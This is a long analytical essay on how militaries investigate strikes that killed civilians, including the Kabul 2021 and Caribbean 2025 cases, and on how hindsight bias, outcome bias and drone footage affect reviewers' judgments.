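Video analysts in Florida reported by chat that children might be present. In the transcript of their conversation, the crew members questioned those reports, complained about them and kept looking for weapons. The commander on the ground could not watch the video and relied on what others told him. He approved an attack, and American helicopters fired on the vehicles. The US military counted 15 or 16 dead, while Afghan elders counted 23, including two small boys.

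Major General Timothy McHale, who led the US investigation, blamed poorly functioning command posts as well as "inaccurate and unprofessional reporting" by the Predator crew. General Stanley McChrystal, then the senior commander in Afghanistan, reprimanded or admonished six officers.

These findings depend little on hindsight, because the analysts had raised the possibility of children before the attack. McHale did not need to know how the attack ended to ask why their warnings had weakened by the time they reached the ground commander. The transcript also recorded the crew's reasons for doubting the warnings, which video could not have shown.

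Transcripts can also be unfair, because crews on long shifts swear, joke and speculate, and a coarse remark can make a reasonable decision sound callous. Investigators therefore need to check whether what the crew said changed what the commander was told. McHale's findings indicate that it did in Uruzgan.

### Kabul: the child on the video

On 29 August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a US strike team tracked a white Toyota Corolla around Kabul for eight hours. Three days earlier, a bomber had killed 13 American troops and at least 170 Afghans at the airport. The team believed the car was about to be used in another attack. Its driver was Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation. A drone fired a missile as the car stood in his family's courtyard, killing Ahmadi and nine others, seven of them children.

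Lieutenant General Sami Said, the US Air Force's inspector general, led the main review. The review's summary, the Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), says his team interviewed 29 people under oath, 22 of them directly involved. Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021) reports that the team also had the data, intelligence and communications of the people who carried out the strike.

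Said concluded that the strike team had wrongly linked intelligence about a threat to this house and this car. After that, ordinary events seemed to confirm the suspicion. The airport bomber had used a computer bag, so people noticed when someone in the Corolla's group handed one over. The support teams operating the surveillance aircraft could add information only through a secure chat, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Confirmation Bias’ Cited in Erroneous Strike That Killed 10 Civilians in Afghanistan*.

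Reviewers who studied the video found evidence that a child was at the compound two minutes before the launch. Said did not think this proved that the team had been careless. He told reporters that the child was "100 per cent not obvious; you have to be looking for it", according to the NZ Herald. He also acknowledged that he had had weeks to study the data, while the strike team had to absorb it as events unfolded. The Pentagon's summary ends with the same caution, that what is clear now was "understandably less so in real-time".

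Said, the official reviewer, recognised the danger of hindsight and tried to correct for it, but it is harder to say whether he corrected by the right amount. The team had eight hours to question whether Ahmadi was a terrorist but only minutes to see who was in the courtyard. General Kenneth McKenzie, the head of Central Command, said that this "was not a rushed strike", as quoted in Gulf News' *Botched drone strike in Kabul started with wrong car*. But Said thought the eight-hour timeline had made careful analysis difficult, according to Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike*. Lack of time is a good explanation for missing a blurred figure on the video, but a much weaker one for spending eight hours interpreting innocent errands as preparations for an attack.

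The question about the child also depends on what the team had been assigned to do. According to an official quoted in ABC13's *US military admits it killed 10 civilians*, operators watched the courtyard for up to four or five minutes, with children present. Anyone assigned to check for children before the strike should have been looking for them, but if nobody had the task of searching for civilians, the fault lay partly with whoever had organised the work. Said's recommendations support this view. He wanted better checks for civilians and, as Baldor (2021) reports in *No troops disciplined in US strike killing Afghan civilians*, people alongside the strike team whose job was to challenge its conclusions.

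Said found no violation of law and no criminal negligence. He left discipline to the chain of command, and neither of the generals who reviewed his findings recommended any. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin accepted this in December 2021. Steven Kwon, the founder of Ahmadi's aid organisation, asked how the military could kill ten people and "hold no one accountable in any way".

The public learned much of this only because of outside pressure. The New York Times sued for the video and published about 25 minutes of it in January 2022. A year later, a lawsuit also led to the release of 66 partly redacted pages of Central Command's earlier investigation, according to JURIST's *New York Times releases redacted US military report* (2023). Washington Examiner's *New documents show US knew botched Afghan strike killed civilians within hours* reports that those pages indicated US officials had known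 within hours that the strike had killed civilians. That is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's explanation that its inaccurate early statements had reflected what people genuinely believed.

### The second strike of 2 September 2025

On 2 September 2025 US forces attacked a speedboat in the Caribbean that the Trump administration said was carrying drugs. Eleven people died, and President Trump published an edited video of the attack that day. In late November the Washington Post reported that two men had survived the first strike and that a second strike killed them. The White House confirmed that Admiral Frank Bradley had ordered the second strike and said it was lawful.

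Video showed the survivors during the about 40 minutes between the two strikes. Members of Congress who watched the recording in December disagreed about what they had seen. Jim Himes, a Democrat, described two men in distress on a destroyed vessel. Tom Cotton, a Republican, thought the men were trying to right the boat so they could continue.

Their dispute had little to do with hindsight. The law of war forbids attacking shipwrecked people who have stopped fighting, and the Pentagon's Law of War Manual gives an order to fire on the shipwrecked as an example of a clearly illegal order. Many lawyers also reject the administration's claim to be in an armed conflict with drug gangs. If they are right, the first strike was unlawful too. Bradley had time to study the men, consult lawyers and consider a rescue, so the usual allowance for split-second choices hardly applies.

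The case also shows how control over a recording can affect the public argument. The administration published a clip of the first strike at once, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said in December that the Pentagon would not release the full video to the public, so most people had to choose between politicians' descriptions of it. The Pentagon's official figure of 153 civilians killed by US operations in 2025 also excludes these deaths because it leaves out the boat strikes, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026).

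### How often reviews lead to punishment

The outcomes give little support to the fear that recordings lead to unfair punishment. Hathaway and Khan found that the US military had accepted just over 215 of the casualty reports as credible, meaning that a strike had more likely than not harmed civilians. About 25 of these, just under 12 percent, led to a full investigation. Only a quarter included any further review, recommendation or lesson. The records contained one "potential" violation of the rules of engagement and no disciplinary action.

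Reviews do sometimes lead to punishment. In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in the Afghan city of Kunduz, killing 42 staff and patients. The military found no war crime but disciplined sixteen people. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Leadership Failures at Many Levels*, the military's report called it "unreasonable" for the ground or aircraft commander to think the target was lawful. By contrast, Said described the mistake in Kabul as "not unreasonable", as quoted in Euronews' *Pentagon watchdog finds no misconduct in mistaken Afghan airstrike* (2021).

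The contrast suggests that reviewers considered more than the number of deaths. Two famous cases cannot prove this, and the difference may also reflect the fact that the hospital belonged to a prominent organisation that demanded answers. Formal discipline is also an incomplete measure of blame, because a commander may lose a promotion without being charged. Files on completed strikes also don't include commanders who held fire because they feared a review.

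The lack of punishment does not show that the reviewers were fair, either. They all belonged to the force that carried out the strikes, and often to the same unit. A unit reviewing a December 2016 strike near Raqqa wrote a single paragraph saying it found no evidence of civilian casualties.

### The complaint that reviews excuse too much

Hathaway and Khan argue that the US military's system led it to dismiss real deaths and learn too little from them. Khan and colleagues at the New York Times visited the sites of 60 incidents that the military had accepted and about three dozen that it had rejected or not yet assessed. They verified nearly twice as many civilian casualties as the military had acknowledged. They could examine only sites they could identify and reach, so the ratio may not hold for the whole campaign. But military assessors had visited the site in only one of more than 1,300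 cases and had interviewed survivors or witnesses in only one other.

When the video was missing, too short or obscured by smoke, the assessors usually treated claims of civilian harm as unproven, which favoured the attackers. After a strike on a former bakery in the Syrian town of Tabqa, the available footage lasted two minutes, and heat and smoke obscured the area. The military told the public that there was "insufficient evidence" of harm to civilians, without mentioning how poor its own evidence was.

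The files also contain rare evidence about casualty predictions. In June 2015, Dutch aircraft bombed a car-bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq. US planners had prepared the attack, and the estimate was zero civilian deaths. The explosives in the factory blew up and destroyed much of the district, and a military investigation estimated that as many as 70 civilians died.

The US Air Force's chief of targets in the campaign told the investigators that staff had spent hours "working and reworking" the target to get an estimate low enough for approval. They could do this by choosing weapons with a smaller radius, which does reduce harm. But it did not reduce the danger from the explosives, which the standard method leaves out of the calculation. A commander who saw only the final figure could sincerely believe that the strike was safe, while the staff could believe that the commander had demanded that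 figure. Investigators therefore need every version of an estimate and the reasons for each change.

In another case, planners preparing to bomb a house in early 2017 saw three children on the roof and sent the plan back. The next day the revised estimate included the children, but the planners had also reclassified the house from a place where fighters slept to a weapons factory. Because a weapons factory was a more valuable target, the strike could proceed without approval from a higher authority. Khan later found that twelve civilians had died and saw no sign of an Islamic State target there. The planners may have reclassified the house because of new intelligence, but the timing deserved an explanation.

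Before a March 2016 strike on a suspected chemical weapons site in Mosul, surveillance video showed ten children playing nearby. Planners decided that the children were passing through and that bombing at night would protect them. One participant in the meeting objected that, given local customs, the children probably lived there. This warning came before the attack, so it was not a product of hindsight. The military later accepted that ten children had died but concluded that the coalition had "fully complied" with the law of war.

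The closest match to the choice between options A and B is a November 2016 attack on a vehicle in Mosul. Planners used larger munitions than they needed, to save the less destructive ones for later targets. The reviewer found no legal breach but wrote that saving munitions should not have predominated in the commander's assessment. A force may save scarce weapons, but the criticism was sensible because civilians near the vehicle faced a greater risk for the sake of strikes that might never happen.

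Hathaway and Khan conclude that some "mistakes" could count as crimes if courts accept recklessness as enough. But the main proposal in the section on reform, which Hathaway wrote without Khan, is to make states correct the systems that keep producing the same errors. Convicting one targeting officer would not fix an inaccurate strike log or a badly designed estimate.

### The military's reply

When The New York Times published the casualty files in December 2021, a spokesman for Central Command replied that mistakes happen even with the best technology, because information can be incomplete or people can misinterpret it. He said the military worked hard to avoid harm, investigated every credible case and tried to learn from its mistakes.

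Military officials also point to the conditions during the battles for Mosul and Raqqa. Surveillance drones were in such demand that crews could spend little time watching a site before or after a strike. Islamic State controlled many of the places where people had died. A senior official told Khan that the battle moved too fast for teams to follow and interview neighbours.

According to a summary by the University of Pennsylvania's CERL, Geoffrey Corn, the law professor who testified for General Gotovina's defence, warns of "mistake magnification", in which one error can define how the public sees a whole war. The warning is fair when people judge thousands of unseen strikes by a single shocking video. It applies less to Hathaway and Khan, who studied over a thousand files and found recurring faults.

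The military's points explain many errors made before an attack and are a good reason not to treat each one as misconduct. They explain the weak reviews less well. Assessors working months later did not face the pilot's time pressure, and they could have telephoned the survivors journalists had offered to put them in touch with. The speed of the battle also cannot explain why the military did not reopen rejected claims when better evidence arrived.

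### The American civilian-harm programme

In August 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan that addressed many of these criticisms. The Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response programme called for deeper analysis before an attack, including real-time mapping of where civilians were (Allam 2026, *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*). It also aimed to improve how the military investigated harm and applied the lessons. A Civilian Protection Center of Excellence opened in 2023 to support the work and train staff.

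The Trump administration dismantled most of the programme in 2025. The centre's staff fell from 40 in January to nine by December, according to an unreleased Pentagon report described in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026). Two defence officials told Turse that it still had nine staff in July 2026. Staff across the whole programme fell from nearly 200 to about two dozen, according to *Pentagon cut its civilian-harm unit from nearly 200 staff* (Direct Message News, 2026).

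The centre also scrapped a database of civilian-harm records and developed an AI assistant to speed up assessments. The assistant might help nine people search files and compare reports, but it cannot recover unsaved video. Without a shared database, repeated mistakes are also harder to notice. Officials told Turse that the centre's remaining staff could not investigate major incidents such as the Minab school strike.

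Wes Bryant, the centre's former chief of harm assessments, thinks the Pentagon kept a remnant mainly to claim that it was following the law. Bryant lost his job in the cuts and is not a neutral witness, but senior officers had opposed them too. Raw Story's *‘Bombs away!’ Hegseth axed program that kept troops from killing civilians* (2026), which summarises a ProPublica investigation, reports that every top military commander rebuffed Hegseth's push to dismantle the programme, including General Erik Kurilla, then head of Central Command. The commanders responsible for carrying out strikes evidently did not see the programme simply as a threat to their freedom to act.

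Current and former officials told Allam that the programme would almost certainly have reduced civilian casualties over the following year. That is plausible, particularly where old target data were the problem. But the programme had barely begun to work before the cuts, and nobody has measured its effect.

In August 2026, Rose and Allam reported in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* that the backlash might lead to a partial restoration of the program. The following month, a group of countries met at NATO headquarters to discuss protecting civilians in combat. The United States had helped found the group but sent no delegation, according to *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* (Allam and Rose, 2026).

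## Does watching a recording make reviewers judge more harshly?

Knowing how an attack ended usually makes people judge the decision more harshly. There is much less evidence that watching a recording has this effect, and some evidence suggests the opposite. No published experiment seems to have tested this directly by showing some military reviewers the video of a strike, giving others a written account, and telling both groups the same outcome. The best evidence comes from studies of students, judges, police video and football referees, and from one experiment that included soldiers.

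### How a known ending changes judgment

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003, a reprint of a 1975 paper) reports the experiment that started this research. About 370 students in Israel read short accounts of real events, such as a war between British troops and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Some read only the account. Others also read a sentence saying how the event had ended, which was false for most of them. Everyone then estimated how likely each of four outcomes had been, given the facts in the account.

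The table shows the average estimates for the war in Nepal, in percent.

| Outcome | Students who read no ending | Students who read that this was the ending |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8 | 57.2 |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3 | 38.4 |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3 | 48.0 |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3 | 27.0 |

In all 24 such comparisons across the events, students gave an outcome a higher probability if they believed it had happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

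The ending also changed which facts seemed important. One sentence in the account said that British officers had learned caution after early defeats. In one class, students who read that the British had won rated that sentence's relevance at 5.78 out of 7, compared with 4.11 among those who read that the Gurkhas had won. The one warning about the children beside the rocket launcher could stand out to an investigator in the same way.

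Fischhoff then asked other students to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome. They still overestimated what they would have known. People can learn something about the odds from an outcome, so the rise in their estimates may be partly justified. But people who do not notice the change cannot correct for it.

FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of repeated experiments, lists one successful replication of the original experiment and two failed ones. The successful replication, in 2021, had 890 participants and found a clear effect. After one of the failures, in 2025, the researchers concluded that the original experiment does not replicate well. The failures are a reason to doubt the size of the effect in this task, but researchers have found hindsight bias in hundreds of other studies with different tasks.

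### Outcome bias and negligence

An investigator who avoids hindsight bias could still be unfair because of outcome bias. Suppose the log shows that the commander had good evidence of only a 5 percent chance that a building was occupied. An investigator with outcome bias accepts that figure but still thinks worse of the decision because the building turned out to be full.

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, tested whether a decision's outcome affects how people rate it even when they are told the odds. Twenty American students rated 15 medical decisions on a scale from −3, "incorrect and inexcusable", to 3, "clearly correct". In one case, a physician chose a heart operation that kills 8 percent of patients but relieves pain and adds five years to life expectancy. The average rating was 0.85 when the patient survived and −0.05 when he died. Across all the matched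 cases, ratings averaged 0.70 points higher after a success than after a failure.

Many of these students remembered their earlier answer to the same case and repeated it, which probably weakened the effect. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart cases with 692 people, each of whom read only one ending. The effect was larger, between about 0.8 and 1.1 standard deviations. It was still about 0.6 among people who said outcomes should not count, although that estimate is much less precise.

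The two biases can work together. *Outcome Effects, Moral Luck and the Hindsight Bias* (2023) reports ten experiments with 2,043 participants. A harmful outcome led people to think harm had been more probable, and then to find more negligence and guilt.

An experiment about a flood comes closest to the legal question of precautions. In Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, 76 Stanford students listened to evidence about a city with a new drawbridge. If ice or a loose boat jammed under it in winter, the river could flood. An operator who could raise the bridge would cost $100,000 a year, and a flood would cause $1 million of damage. The precaution was therefore worth its cost if

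probability of a flood in a given year > 100,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 10%

Two groups heard nearly identical testimony. In the group that heard it at a planning meeting, before any flood, 24 percent wanted to hire the operator. In the group that heard it at a trial, after a flood had damaged a bakery, 57.7 percent held the city liable for not hiring one.

A commander who attacks without waiting ten minutes for a drone to count the people nearby has made a choice similar to the city's. Most of the students who had not heard of a flood agreed with the city's decision, and most of those who had heard of one called it negligent. Some of the difference may come from the setting, because a trial, unlike a planning meeting, directs attention to blame. The groups were also small, with about 25 people in each.

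### Judges, soldiers and pilots

Investigators have training that undergraduates lack, and it might protect them from hindsight bias. Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* summarises a 2016 experiment by Aileen Oeberst and Ingke Goeckenjan with 84 German judges. Judges who knew the outcome of a criminal case found the harm more foreseeable than those who did not, and more of them found the defendant negligent. The judges were young, averaging 31, and earlier studies of judges had given mixed results.

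*Outcome Bias and Expertise in Investigations under International Humanitarian Law* (Broude and Levy, 2019) reports the only experiment of this kind on the law of war. Participants judged three imaginary military decisions, one of them based on the Kunduz tanker strike. Some read that civilians had died and others that none had, but the facts known to the commander were the same.

The participants were Australian officers, students in Melbourne, and Israeli students with and without combat experience. *How do you judge tough military decisions?* (Furze, 2019), a report on the research, quotes Levy as saying there was "bias across all groups". Participants tended to call an attack unlawful if it had ended badly and lawful if it had ended well. The Australian officers were less affected than most, and the Israeli students with combat experience were the least affected.

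This suggests that an investigating board should include people who have made such decisions themselves. But a small outcome effect does not prove good judgment, because a reviewer who excuses every strike, however many people die, also shows no outcome bias. Veterans may also sympathise with the commander for reasons unrelated to the evidence.

Experience does not always prevent outcome bias. PsyPost's *Even seasoned pilots fall prey to outcome bias* describes a study in which 60 qualified pilots judged flying decisions. The bias persisted among those with more than 2,000 hours in command.

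### Video, outcomes and slow motion

An experiment on police video gives little support for the idea that video reduces these biases by letting reviewers see what happened for themselves. Roche, Fenimore and Taylor (2022), in *But did they get it “right”?*, showed 943 young American adults the same short, poor-quality clip from a police body camera. The clip showed officers using deadly force against a Black civilian in an ambiguous situation. The researchers then gave different participants different endings.

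Participants found the officers' actions more appropriate when they read that the civilian had been holding a weapon. Everyone watched the same clip, so the difference came from what they believed about it. But no participants judged the incident from a written report alone, so the experiment cannot show whether video makes the bias stronger or weaker.

The best evidence that a recording itself can mislead reviewers concerns playback speed. In four experiments reported in *Slow Motion Increased Perceived Intent* (Converse, Caruso and Burns, 2016), 1,610 people watched surveillance footage of a real murder or violent contact in American football. Slow motion could make viewers see the action as more intentional than it seemed at normal speed, partly because they felt the person on screen had more time to act. According to Chicago Booth's *Slow-Motion Video Makes Juries More Likely to Convict*,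 this happened even when viewers knew how much time had really passed.

An investigator who plays ten seconds of drone video at quarter speed has forty seconds to search it, and can then replay it. A figure in a doorway that the crew could easily have missed may seem obvious to the investigator.

Studies of slow motion with football referees, however, have had mixed results. *The impact of video speed on the decision-making process of sports officials* found that referees who watched high-impact tackles in slow motion chose more severe punishments. But in *Is the perception of intent by association football officials influenced by video playback speed?*, slow motion made no significant difference to how intentional elite officials thought an offence was. The researchers limited that conclusion to highly trained officials, and it is unclear whether military investigators resemble them.

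Slow motion can even favour the person using force. *Slow motion in films and video clips* discusses the footage of white police officers beating Rodney King, a Black motorist, in Los Angeles. In slow motion, the violence looked less harmful and King seemed to play a more active part.

In all of these studies, viewers can see the actions of the person they are judging. Drone video shows the people under attack, not the commander, so slow motion may do little to make the commander's intentions look worse. It seems more likely to affect judgments of what the commander could have noticed.

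### The camera's point of view

Camera position also affects reviewers' judgments. The psychologist Daniel Lassiter and colleagues found that people are more likely to think a confession voluntary when the recording of the interrogation shows only the suspect than when it also shows the detective. Viewers seem to give the most responsibility to the person who stands out on the screen.

A recording can also make reviewers more lenient, even when it shows somebody coming to harm. Police body-camera video has this effect for the officer wearing the camera, because the officer is mostly out of view. In eight experiments published in 2019, Broderick Turner, Eugene Caruso and colleagues compared body-camera and dashboard-camera video of the same incidents, and found that viewers of the body-camera video judged the officer's actions less intentional.

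Drone footage resembles body-camera footage in that reviewers see the view from the crew's sensor and never see the commander. But it is filmed from far above, often without sound or colour.

*Above the law* (Krebs, 2023) examines how aerial footage affects military decisions, using US and Israeli investigations of four operations between 2009 and 2021. In one of these operations, during the 2014 Gaza war, drone operators mistook several children for Hamas operatives. The attack killed four of them and injured four others. An Israeli military investigation attributed the mistake to a misreading of the drone images.

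Krebs sorts the problems into three groups: technical problems, such as a narrow field of view or a failed camera; cognitive problems, such as confirmation bias; and problems that come from working with the machine, including automation bias and the loss of human skills. Krebs argues that together these problems can replace the real people on the ground with "avatars", images that those people have no effective way to refute. Krebs also warns that a view from above can dehumanise people by removing the details that make them individuals.

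Krebs accepts that commanders need this footage and wants them to use it better. The evidence comes from a few failed attacks whose investigations became public, so it cannot show how often aerial video misleads people or prevents mistakes. It also mostly concerns people deciding whether to attack, rather than people reviewing the decision later.

Still, a reviewer sees the same grey figures as the crew. If the height and missing detail make it harder for the crew to care about those figures, the reviewer will have the same difficulty. A reviewer who starts from the crew's description of the figures as fighters may also see them that way.

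Footage from above probably makes reviewers too lenient in some ways and too harsh in others. They may be too lenient in judging what the commander intended and the harm to people who appear only as shapes. Once they know where the children were, they may also be too harsh on an operator who failed to spot them. Nobody has measured which effect is larger, and the balance could differ between a public prosecutor and a board of officers. Real military reviews rarely lead to punishment, which suggests that the lenient effect is often larger, though loyalty and missing evidence could explain that without any effect of the camera.

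Wording can also shape a reviewer's view. *The legalization of truth in international fact finding*, which describes earlier experiments by Krebs, argues that legal language triggers biases that make it harder to convey controversial facts. An investigator could reduce that risk by establishing what happened before asking whether to call it a war crime.

### The overrides that nobody reviews

Even an unbiased reviewer can draw the wrong conclusion from a biased selection of cases. Suppose commanders override the model 100 times, and in 10 cases the attack kills more civilians than the option the model recommended would have. If a board investigates only those 10, it sees only overrides that ended badly and may conclude that commanders should follow the model.

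But the same 10 files could come from two very different forces. In this example, each bad override led to five extra deaths. In Force A, 60 of the other 90 overrides saved two lives each and 30 made no difference. In Force B, none of the other 90 made any difference.

| | Force A | Force B |
|---|---|---|
| The 10 overrides that ended worse | 50 more deaths | 50 more deaths |
| The other 90 overrides | 120 fewer deaths | No difference |
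| All 100 overrides | 70 fewer deaths | 50 more deaths |

Overriding saved lives in Force A but led to more deaths in Force B. The board cannot tell which force it is reviewing, so it has learned nothing about whether overriding was sound overall.

A review that covers only the cases with bad results could also misidentify their cause. Suppose commanders skipped a second look at the video in 8 of the 10 cases with bad results and in 72 of the 90 other cases. The rate is 80 percent in both groups, but reviewers who saw only the first group might blame the skipped look. Skipping it may still be careless, even though these figures give no sign that it caused the bad results.

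The board can still learn from the 10 files that, for example, a map was out of date or a radio had failed. To judge the practice of overriding, it needs a random sample of all the overrides, and preferably of the cases in which commanders followed the model too. Even then, the board must estimate what the rejected option would have done, which nobody can observe, and it should not rely only on the model whose accuracy is in dispute.

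Organisations seldom collect such a sample. Baron and Hershey point out that governments do not usually set up inquiries into decisions that turned out well.

### Does it help to forbid hindsight?

American police law has a rule much like the Rendulic rule. In *Graham v. Connor* (1989), police had injured Dethorne Graham, a diabetic man, while he was having an insulin reaction. The US Supreme Court held that judges must assess an officer's use of force from the perspective of a reasonable officer on the scene, not with "the 20/20 vision of hindsight". They must also take into account that officers often make split-second decisions in tense and uncertain conditions.

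This sets the right question, but a judge's instruction may not be enough to make people able to answer it. Kamin and Rachlinski tested an instruction with almost the same wording in a third version of the flood trial. The judge reminded participants that hindsight is always 20/20 and asked them to think of ways events could have turned out differently. With the reminder, 56.0 percent of participants held the city liable, compared with 57.7 percent without it.

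The experiment had about 25 people in each group, so the margin of error on the difference is about 27 percentage points either way, and it could have missed even a fairly large benefit. But the result fits the earlier research that Kamin and Rachlinski review, in which people did no better when researchers urged them to try harder, paid them for unbiased answers or warned them about the bias. It also fits Aiyer and colleagues' finding that people who think outcomes should not count still let them affect their judgments. An investigator who acknowledges the danger of hindsight, as the general who reviewed the Kabul strike did, may therefore still be affected by it.

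Experiments have had more success when participants had to write down reasons why a different outcome might have occurred. According to Palo Alto University, this technique has reduced and sometimes eliminated hindsight bias, but as of 2016 nobody had tested it on judges deciding criminal negligence. An investigator of the rocket launcher strike could use only facts known beforehand to write out how the attack might have ended with nobody hurt. The investigator should also write out how it might have ended even worse, because a list of only harmless outcomes would read like a defence of the commander.

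A ban on hindsight can also go too far. If judges consider only the final seconds, they may excuse an officer whose earlier mistakes created the emergency. In *Barnes v. Felix* (2025), the Supreme Court rejected a rule that had limited courts to considering the moment of the threat. Reviewing only the final seconds of a drone strike that followed hours of surveillance carries the same risk.

### What reviewers should see first

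A fairer review could begin with only what was on the commander's screen, at the original size and at normal speed. The slow-motion experiments give some support for leaving slow motion out of this first viewing. *Slow motion increases perceived intent* (Bownds, 2016) reprints the summary of four further experiments with 2,737 people, in which seeing both speeds reduced the bias but did not remove it. Medical Xpress (2016) reports that people who saw the murder footage at both speeds were still just under twice as likely to choose first-degree murder as those who saw it only at normal speed.

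Victims could seriously object to a review that never looks beyond the screen. The screen may have shown nothing because the operator had zoomed in on the wrong building or because a badly designed program had buried the warning, and the reviewer would then blame nobody. After recording a judgment from the first viewing, the reviewer should therefore open the whole archive, slow the video down if that helps, and ask what a competent staff would have found in time. Krebs also recommends making the limits of aerial footage clear, drawing attention to disagreements about what it shows, and giving more prominence to non-visual information. In a review, this could mean putting a scout's radio message expressing doubt beside the video instead of in an appendix.

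Withholding the outcome at first has stronger support, because reviewers cannot be swayed by an outcome they do not know. In the flood experiment, people who had not heard about a flood were far less critical of the city. In the rocket launcher case, reviewers would first receive the predictions of 4 and 9 deaths, the age of the data, the radio traffic and the video up to the launch. They would write down whether option B was reasonable and what they would have checked. Then they would learn how many people had died, and would have to explain any change of mind.

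Several reviewers should do this separately, because experts can disagree even when none of them knows an outcome. The academics and officers in the proportionality experiment by Statman and colleagues did.

Hiding the outcome from reviewers is difficult in practice. A reviewer who receives a file from an investigating board will guess that something went wrong, and reviewers will already know how a famous strike ended. German courts cannot easily hide the outcome from judges, because the harm is part of the offence of negligence. Oeberst and Goeckenjan suggested a smaller step: giving expert witnesses only the information that the defendant had at the time.

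Hiding the outcome can also hide evidence, since a death toll far above the prediction may point to an unreported warning or a false entry in the log. If the armed force decides what goes into the first file, it can leave out whatever embarrasses it. Someone independent should check the file, and the reviewers must see the outcome before they finish.

### Reviewing successes, and separating safety from punishment

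Reviewing decisions with good outcomes as well would deal with the selection problem. It would also make a blind first stage more workable, because reviewers could no longer assume that a file meant a disaster. Levy suggested to Furze that military adjudicators should see more decisions, with both good and bad outcomes. The evidence that this reduces bias is indirect. Many of Baron and Hershey's students gave matched cases the same rating because they remembered judging the decision before, but nobody has shown that this habit would last on a real military board.

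A board should use the sample of strikes to judge the overall practice, but still judge each harmful strike on its own facts, because good decisions do not excuse a careless one. Otherwise, victims might fear that the successful strikes would make the one that harmed them look like an acceptable exception. Reviewing successful strikes can also expose fault, because reviewers can find commanders who ignored a warning and were lucky.

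Fear of later judgment may change what commanders do. Levy told Furze that people who expect others to judge them in hindsight take fewer risks, and worried that commanders might become afraid to act. Such caution could protect civilians if commanders avoid strikes that endanger them, but it would put civilians in danger if commanders left a rocket launcher free to fire on a town.

Another proposal is to separate the inquiry that tries to prevent the next mistake from the one that decides on punishment. The US Air Force does something similar after plane crashes. A safety board takes confidential statements, and a separate board prepares a public report. An operator who does not fear punishment may admit to having ignored the screen or misunderstood the software. That is a good reason to separate the inquiries, but no experiment seems to show that doing so makes reviewers less prone to hindsight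 bias.

Confidentiality can also hide the most important admission from the victims. States have a legal duty to investigate possible violations, as *Whose perception of justice?* emphasises, so a safety inquiry cannot replace a legal one. Trust in military investigations may already be low. Israeli strikes in April 2024 killed seven people in a World Central Kitchen aid convoy. According to InDaily's *Can the Israeli military be trusted to investigate itself?* (2026), an investigation found serious operational failures, two commanders lost their ranks and three officers were reprimanded, but military investigators did not recommend a further investigation. A private safety report would do little to reassure the victims' families.

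The video, logs and predictions should therefore go to both inquiries, and only the statements given to the safety board should remain confidential. Prosecutors could still use the recordings and question the witnesses themselves. The drawback is that the families might never hear what an operator admitted in private.
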